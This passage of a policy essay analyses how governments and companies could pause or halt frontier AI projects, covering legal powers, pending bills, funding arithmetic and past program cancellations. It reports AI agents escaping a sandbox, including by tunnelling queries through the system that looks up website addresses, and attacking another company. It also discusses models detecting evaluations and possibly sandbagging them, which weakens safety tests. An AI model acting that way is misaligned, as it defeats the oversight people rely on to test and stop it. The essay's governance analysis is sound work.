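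The US government's own best-known AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as fusion and materials. The program is not meant to build a general system that competes with the companies' models, and two dozen organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed that December to take part. The order provided no money and required the department to work within its appropriations. Congress had already given the department $150 million for similar work in 2025. If the mission's money stays spread across existing laboratory budgets, opponents will find it harder to get a separate vote on it than they did on the Super Collider.

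The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Form | Who could order a halt | By what power | How quickly | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | President or department head | Authority over the department's staff | Hours to days | The same officials or their successors |
| Government laboratory | Congress | Refusing an appropriation, or a law forbidding the work | Months | A later Congress |
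| Companies under contract | The department buying the work | Termination clause | Days, but only for the government's share | The department, with a new contract |
| Companies under government direction | Commerce secretary | Export controls, which affect use more than development | Days | Commerce secretary, or a court |
| International laboratory | Governing council | Founding agreement | Days to months, depending on the voting rule | The council |
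| International laboratory | Host government | National law and control of the site | Days | The host government |

### Stopping a government laboratory

A president could tell the energy or defense secretary to stop a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and staff could do it within hours. The 1974 limits on withholding money would be less of an obstacle than in halting an aircraft or a collider, because staff could spend the same appropriation on safety research, as long as the law providing it allowed that use. The limits would matter more if the president wanted to cancel the program and withhold its funding. The president or a successor could reverse either order just as quickly.

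Congress would normally need months to refuse an appropriation or ban a type of AI training, and the president could veto its bill. Secrecy would weaken Congress's control further, because most members might know too little about the program to ask for a separate vote.

A quick order also requires someone to warn the president in time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. She also wants both technical staff and leaders to be able to trigger an emergency pause. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models.

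The checkpoints are probably the most useful part of this plan because they change what happens when officials can't decide. The nuclear aircraft program continued through fourteen reviews, since the reviewers only gave advice and work went on unless someone stopped it. With checkpoints, a slow or divided board would delay the next model. The board is less certain to work, because if the president could dismiss its members, it could delay him but hardly overrule him.

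### Companies under contract or under orders

Federal agencies can generally end a contract for their own convenience and pay the contractor's costs to date. That was enough to stop work on the nuclear aircraft, because General Electric had no other customer for a nuclear jet engine. But an AI company that loses a government contract keeps its other customers, along with its staff, computers and models.

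To stop private work, the government needs power over the company itself. It used one such power in June 2026 against two Anthropic models it had not commissioned. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days after the public release of Fable 5, Amazon's chief executive told the White House that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026).

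Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after 18 days, in a letter dated June 30 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore impose and withdraw the order without a vote or a public hearing.

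The legal basis for the department's letter is open to challenge. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department relied on an existing export regulation and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department often uses private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export at all.

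The order stopped people from using the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, so it was not a halt in the sense used for the earlier programs. Export law might also restrict development, because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A laboratory with many foreign researchers could find it hard to work under this rule.

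Since then, the administration has also used less formal pressure. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official said it did not approve releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". In September the White House issued an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led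 by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Pressure of this kind can work within a day if companies want to stay on good terms with the government. But officials can drop it just as fast, and a company may not know what it must do before it can go ahead. The 2014 pause in virus research at least had a published scope and a stated condition for ending.

### How far would withdrawing public money slow the work?

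Suppose a project spends $50 billion a year, of which $15 billion comes from the government, $20 billion from customers and $15 billion from investors. Its next stage will cost $100 billion, so it expects to finish in two years. If progress depends only on spending, withdrawing public money has these effects:

| What happens | Yearly spending left | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government withdraws its $15 billion | $35 billion | 34 months | 10 months |
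| The government withdraws, and new investors replace half of the loss | $42.5 billion | 28 months | 4 months |
| The government withdraws, and investors take fright and withdraw half of their own money | $27.5 billion | 44 months | 20 months |
| The government had been paying $45 billion of the $50 billion, and withdraws it all | $5 billion | 20 years | 18 years |

In general, a project that loses a share *s* of its funding takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long. The delay is small when the government pays a small share, and grows very quickly as that share approaches 100%. Congress could therefore effectively end a project that had few other sources of money, but could only delay one with rich investors and many customers.

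Current government contracts with AI companies are relatively small. In 2025 the Defense Department agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. For a company spending $10 billion a year, losing the full $200 million in one year would cut spending by 2 percent. Even if the cut lasted two years, it would delay a two-year project by only about two weeks.

The calculation leaves out land, electricity, secret data and protection against foreign spies, which a government might supply and investors could not easily replace. Losing these could slow the project more than losing the money. Cheaper training methods, by contrast, would let the company do more with what it had left.

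### The bills before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models were before Congress or in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Control over models | Who would test them | Limits on capability growth |
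|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | No |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval required before release | Independent organizations | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Binding safety standards, and power to block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

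The limits in the SAFE AI Act are the closest thing in these bills to a pause in development. The act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or the inputs companies use to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and his co-authors think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would probably be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, since inspectors can count chips but may disagree about how capable a model is.

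Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face limits on growth until the middle of 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but the sponsors say this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The power might not cover a model that was merely becoming more capable faster than anyone could test it.

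Deciding what counts as too dangerous may be harder than granting the power to act. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, defined protection as acceptable if it ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. To apply that test, a regulator would need some idea of the absolute risk, which the review of virus research failed to provide.

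Other members of Congress have proposed more specific powers:

- A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).
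- A Senate draft reported in September would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported. His bill is the only one of these that amounts to a renunciation.

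Congress has been slow to vote on AI bills. Committees approved eleven over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A new law could also reduce the government's existing power. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

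Powers over companies would probably do little to restrain a laboratory the government ran itself. A commerce secretary who wanted to stop a Defense Department project would be challenging another cabinet member, and the president would settle the dispute. Congress would need to write a separate rule for such a project or put conditions on its funding.

### China, the European Union and Britain

The European Union has the most explicit written power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how the EU hurriedly changed its AI Act in 2023 to cover generative models. Under the final law, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for refusing. These powers were due to start in August 2026. They concern models on the European market, and the act exempts AI used only for military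 or national security purposes, so a member state's secret project would fall outside it.

The EU could also withhold funding. In 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build very large AI computing centers. But stopping payments to a center would not necessarily halt a company's AI project if the company could rent computers elsewhere.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers and has no statutory power to block them. Ministers could stop a government-owned laboratory, and their majority in Parliament would usually protect that decision.

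China's 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion, and regulators can order a service to stop. The rules do not cover research that a company keeps to itself, but Communist Party leaders probably don't need a specific rule to stop it. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's huge share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Stopping a share sale is simpler than stopping research, but Chinese leaders could probably halt a major AI project at least as fast as an American president could, and with less risk that a court or legislature would reverse them.

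### How joint ownership changes the power to stop

Joint ownership can make a halt easier by giving the members less reason to race each other. Brundage argues that one project far ahead of the rest could spend more time on safety, while companies at similar levels have little time to spare. But joint ownership reduces competition only among the members. If the United States and its allies merged their projects without China, they would still face their main foreign competitor.

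Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging Western AGI projects into one. Pooling Western computers might increase the lead over China and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and Western leaders who had created a single project to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down. A merger would also leave fewer outside experts with the skill and motive to expose problems, so the evidence for a halt might take longer to come out. Forethought leans against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very uncertain.

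Joint ownership can also make a project harder to stop because the members have to agree, as CERN's council generally does and as Britain found when it wanted to leave Concorde. How much harder depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose five governments run a laboratory, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of wanting to stop at any given checkpoint.

- If all five must agree to continue, the chance of a halt is about 67 percent.
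- If a majority decides, it is about 6 percent.
- If all five must agree to stop, it is about 0.03 percent.

Real governments would share evidence and influence each other, so the true differences would be smaller. Still, two laboratories with the same members and evidence could behave very differently because one clause in their founding agreements differs.

If any member could stop the work, a government could use that power to demand money or influence, or to give its own companies time to catch up. One compromise would let any member order a short pause, perhaps 30 days, and require a majority to extend it. Members could then respond to a warning at once, but no single government could halt the work indefinitely.

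The host country could also halt the project alone by cutting off the electricity or closing the site, even if the agreement didn't allow it. Other members might guard against this by keeping copies of the models in their own countries, but then closing the site would no longer stop the work.

Closing a shared laboratory could restart the competition it had replaced, because the members' researchers would go home knowing how to build the laboratory's most advanced systems. For a halt to last, the members would also have to promise not to continue the work separately and find a way to check that promise. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to start developing such checks early, including controls built into chips.

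## Whether the same causes would halt an AI project

Someone with the power to halt a state-backed AI project would still need a reason to use it. Earlier governments mostly halted programs because of rising costs or findings about the technology, and some acted only after a new leader took over. An AI project would differ from those programs in ways that make a short pause easier and a cancellation harder.

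| | Halted programs | State-backed AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Income before completion | None | Possible from the first model, if the project may sell access |
| Damaging findings | Mostly high cost or little usefulness | Often that the system can do more than expected |
| Substitute | Missiles, nuclear weapons, ordinary jets, a European collider | Earlier AI models, for some purposes |
| Foreign counterpart | One that officials could tolerate | A rival, in President Trump's view |
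| After a stop | Staff dispersed, and most equipment lost its purpose | Staff, computers and trained models can stay in place |

### Money comes in before the work is finished

A frontier AI project has something usable each time it finishes training a model, and often has customers waiting, whereas the almost 15 miles of tunnel dug in Texas produced no physics results. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for OpenAI's Astra model was so heavy in September that the company temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan.

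Opponents would find it hard to argue that an AI project with early profits had produced nothing for the money, and its customers would become supporters too. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, early profits make restraint less likely for AI than for technologies that earned nothing during development.

A government laboratory working on secret military systems might have no customers, so Congress would see only its yearly cost. In a partly similar case in the early 1990s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Maas mentions the case in a single clause, which is too little to show whether cost or disappointment mattered more. But those machines fell far short of thinking, and a similar project today would have much better results to justify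 its funding.

An AI project could still run short of money. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors doubted AI spending would pay off and worried about how companies would finance it. A lower share price makes it harder for a company to raise new money, which it needs to do for each generation of data centers.

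A slump could also give Congress more power to stop an AI project later, if the government replaced the money that investors withdrew. In the earlier example, the project spends $50 billion a year, $15 billion of it from the government. If investors withdrew $10 billion and the government made up the difference, its share would rise from 30 to 50 percent. Congress could then double the time needed to finish the project by refusing to fund it, whereas before the slump a refusal would have lengthened that time by about 43 percent.

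Budget pressure would still be a poor safety measure, because money is most plentiful when new models are doing things nobody expected, which is when a government is most likely to need a pause. Money is scarcest when investors doubt that AI will work well enough to be profitable.

### A dangerous result is often a promising one

The nuclear aircraft and the Clinch River reactor lost support partly because evidence suggested that nobody needed them. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous can instead increase support for the project.

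In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing the company's work. One was that the company's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. By September 11 the company had released Astra, and customer demand was straining its computers.

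On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, but the models had no human help, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An intelligence agency reading that result would see a threat, but also an inexpensive way to break into networks itself.

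Findings that a system is hard to control are more likely to lead to a halt, because an army gains little from a weapon that may ignore its orders. In July thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped training for two weeks and tightened its security. On September 20 another agent escaped. It was supposed to search for information without internet access, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI stopped training again and also stopped running its most capable models.

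A company, not a government, made these decisions, but they resemble the 2014 pause in virus research, which also followed accidents. Developers can usually close a gap in a sandbox, just as laboratories can usually close a gap in procedure. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Failures of control therefore seem more likely to cause a series of pauses than a cancellation, unless developers can no longer fix the problems.

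Officials may also find it hard to tell whether a model is under control, because a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that in 96 percent of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

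Suppose a board thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and has a test that normally catches 80 percent of such models. If the model passes, the board should lower its estimate to about 5 percent. But if a misbehaving model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96 percent of the time, the test catches only about 3 percent of such models. A pass then lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 19.5 percent. This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may still misbehave. A failed test would still be informative, perhaps more so, because the model would have misbehaved even though it might have expected someone to notice.

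When tests are this weak, the project will probably continue if critics must show that it is dangerous, but stop if its managers must show that it is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and argues that clear evidence that good tests will not be ready in time should itself trigger a pause.

Reviewers would also have less time than they had in the past. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow almost fortyfold in the 19 months that the advisory board on virus research needed.

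### Sixty-one automated systems that governments stopped or banned

Governments have already halted many simpler automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Police forces used them to predict crime, welfare offices to detect fraud, and child protection agencies to identify children at risk. Doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 of the decisions, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, and legal action in 19. Many decisions had several causes.

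So low usefulness was the most common reason here too. But the study is weak evidence about frontier AI, because most of these agencies only stopped using a tool, which did little to stop anyone from developing the technology. No foreign government gained an advantage when the police in Durham, England, stopped using software to assess people's risk of causing harm. And people can go to court over benefits they lost because of a faulty program, but not over a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

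The count has its own problems. Redden and colleagues collected their cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching published material, and they had no comparison group of systems that survived. They classed 18 of the 61 cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, so some of the governments involved may have had no program to halt. They also found that critical or investigative media coverage had played a part in 17 of the 31 cases where agencies were already using the system, but their search relied partly on news stories and so was likely to find cases that journalists had covered.

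### Leaders who would have to overrule their own project

Kennedy could cancel the nuclear aircraft without disowning his own work because he had not started the program, but a president who had founded an AI project would not have that advantage. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on the dangers of AI. Afterwards, Condon reports, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. An accident might change Trump's mind, and a successor might disagree with him, but the next presidential term does not begin until January 2029.

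The staff of an AI project may be more willing to stop than General Electric's engineers were. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

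Warnings like these deserve extra weight because they come from people who would lose something if the program were halted. The biological weapons program became much easier to end once General Wheeler admitted that the Joint Chiefs did not feel strongly about it. But a warning has to reach the leader intact, and Walter Hickel's warning about the supersonic transport did not.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors. Staff could take a safety objection to a panel outside their own chain of command, and someone else could present it to keep the objector anonymous. The panel would have to resolve the objection itself. She also proposes an emergency pause that any staff member could trigger, just as any worker can stop a Toyota production line. Keeping a training run stopped would require approval from increasingly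 senior people, starting within about an hour. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this rule, but each false alarm would do the project little harm.

The project's backers might be harder to overrule than its staff, since they can withdraw money or political support. A governing board could overrule them only if its members did not depend on them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends appointing board members in the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president chooses up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. Unlike the board she proposes, the nuclear safety board can only make recommendations.

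### Would a shared project remove the rival?

In the four main American halts, officials thought the country could tolerate the other side's success, which is harder to believe about AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. Trump's remarks also suggest that he sees Chinese progress as a reason not to stop, which makes China's AI effort a rival and not just a counterpart.

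A joint project between the two countries would remove this rival only if each could be sure that the other had no secret project of its own. Because the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty, the partners would want inspections as well as promises.

If the leading states merged their projects and then paused while one outsider carried on, how long the pause could safely last would depend partly on how fast the computing power needed for training was falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a sixth each year. At that rate, an outsider with a fraction *f* of the shared project's computing power would catch up after ln(1/*f*)/ln 6 years. That is about 15 months with a tenth of the computing power and 31 months with a hundredth.

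These figures depend on the outsider starting with the same methods and improving them at the same rate, which is doubtful if most of the best researchers have joined the shared project. Theft would be quicker. Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but also a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. China might try to slow the project by other means, such as blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

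The outsider would not necessarily become a rival. Members of a shared project might rely on their existing models for defense, as Nixon's advisers relied on nuclear weapons. But those models would lose their defensive value as the outsider caught up. The members would then have to bring the outsider into the project, find a way to stop it, or resume their own work.

### A pause leaves everything in place

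The Super Collider's staff dispersed after Congress cancelled the project. An AI project that pauses can keep its staff, its computers and its models' weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system). It loses very little by pausing, so its leaders can act on a warning before they are sure the warning is right.

Keeping a paused project intact also builds pressure to resume. Suppose a project owns $50 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years. Each idle day costs it about $27 million. Managers can reduce the waste by using the chips and staff for other work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its first pause. Reassigning resources was harder in September, when OpenAI would not run its best models at all.

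Competitors add to the pressure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI's new monitoring also added about a fifth to the computing its later work required. The company has since said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

A government cancelling an AI project would have to deal with its staff and its model weights. Companies would probably hire the researchers within weeks, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights could use it to resume the work. A copied file would be much easier to hide than the biological agents the CIA kept after Nixon's order.

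### Limits agreed in advance

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

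They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that gave each correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Researchers measure it after the first stage of training, when the model has learned from large amounts of text but has not yet practised tasks for rewards (reinforcement learning).

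Perplexity has advantages as a measure. Developers have found ways to get more from the same computing power, so capabilities would keep growing under a limit on computing alone. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity for this reason, though he was unsure it was the right measure for a limit. Pachocki also published OpenAI's record, even though this helped competitors.

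Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and said he was eager to collaborate, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. His main evidence, as summarized in 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), comes from older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

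Kaplan also thinks laboratories could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Honest laboratories might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and some evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

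He would add measures of a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but a model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately do badly on the first two. Perplexity is probably harder for a model to fake but easier for its developer to manipulate. Using both kinds of measure makes sense if someone outside the laboratory can inspect the model's training.

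Better measures would not make anyone obey the limits. Nixon continued the supersonic transport program despite all three of Kennedy's warning signs, and NASA soon expected to exceed the cap on the space station's cost. Companies have also allowed themselves to loosen their own limits. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse described it in 2025, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it.

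A government could do more to enforce a limit on its own project. For example, it could write the limit into the appropriation, which would make spending past it illegal. For private laboratories, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring, but leaves detailed proposals for later.

### How hopeful a reading does the record allow?

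An optimist could point out that the United States gave up working biological weapons while a hostile country kept its own, and that Congress later ended two expensive programs that presidents supported. Maas adds that states have often shown more restraint than people expected at the time.

In some ways, AI would be easier to halt than the earlier technologies. Its leading developers are asking for limits, which General Electric and Boeing never did, and OpenAI stopped training twice in three months although no law required it. A pause destroys nothing, so a government does not have to be certain before ordering one. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, China has as much reason to stop as the United States.

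A pessimist would reply that officials in these cases had substitutes, while many people who work on AI think nothing could replace it. The foreign programs also continued. A foreign airliner did little harm to Americans, but if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, stopping one project would not prevent it while others continued.

In 2023, Altman and Brockman also doubted that superintelligence could be stopped. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, argued that it was becoming cheaper to build and that more groups were trying. Stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and the company released a successor to Astra within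 two months of starting its second pause.

The same causes probably would not lead a government to cancel an AI project, since none of the halted programs promised as much as AI does. Pauses of a few weeks are probably feasible, because they have already happened. The record is least helpful for pauses of a year or more, which would give researchers time to solve hard safety problems but would also give a rival time to catch up. The virus research pauses lasted that long, but officials did not see foreign laboratories as rivals during the first one, and few people had a stake in the work.

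### Design features that the cases support

Most of these features would be easier to adopt before a project had its own constituency.

| Feature | Case that supports it | In an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | NIH decided which of the virus projects it funded were urgent enough to continue | A team that estimates risk and has no part in managing the project |
| Scheduled decisions | The nuclear aircraft outlasted fourteen reviews, none of which could stop it | Votes before training, after pretraining, before internal use and before the model gets wider access |
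| Written conditions for resuming | The 2014 pause had a clear condition, but nothing happened when officials missed their deadline | Named tests, and a date by which reviewers must decide |
| A trial before full resumption | After 2017, HHS reviewed only four virus proposals in about seven years | One model goes through the new process before the others |
| A separate decision on the riskiest work | Kissinger's staff separated biological weapons from chemical ones | Officials can stop one line of research without ending the project |
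| Other work for staff | Fort Detrick's laboratories moved to civilian research | Safety research on existing models |
| A way out for partners | The Concorde treaty had no break clause | Members can leave or call a pause without breaking the agreement |

Independent reviewers also need to get their findings to decision-makers in time. The report by Richard Garwin's panel on the supersonic transport came out only after the decisive votes. A secret AI project could not publish everything, but the law could require reviewers to send their findings to the president and a few members of Congress from both parties at the same time.

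For scheduled decisions, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority of the board to approve each step. She would also require staff to report an AI system's abilities at a level well below the one that triggers a pause. This would give officials some of the warning they need to choose the conditions for resuming before they are under pressure to resume.

OpenAI's September statements show how much the wording of those conditions can matter. The company told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge. In its technical report, quoted by Kahn, it promised more specifically to confirm that it had closed the gap in the sandbox and to have testers attack the system again. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had done both, but not whether the results were good enough, because the company set no standard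 for them. The second escape showed that the repairs OpenAI had announced in August were inadequate.

A stricter condition could be impossible to meet. American reactor designers must show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a comparable safety case before AI training resumes, but concedes that nobody can yet make a full one for models much more advanced than today's. The virus research pause might never have ended if officials had set such a condition. A government that sets a condition this strict for AI should decide beforehand who may extend the pause and when to cancel the project instead.
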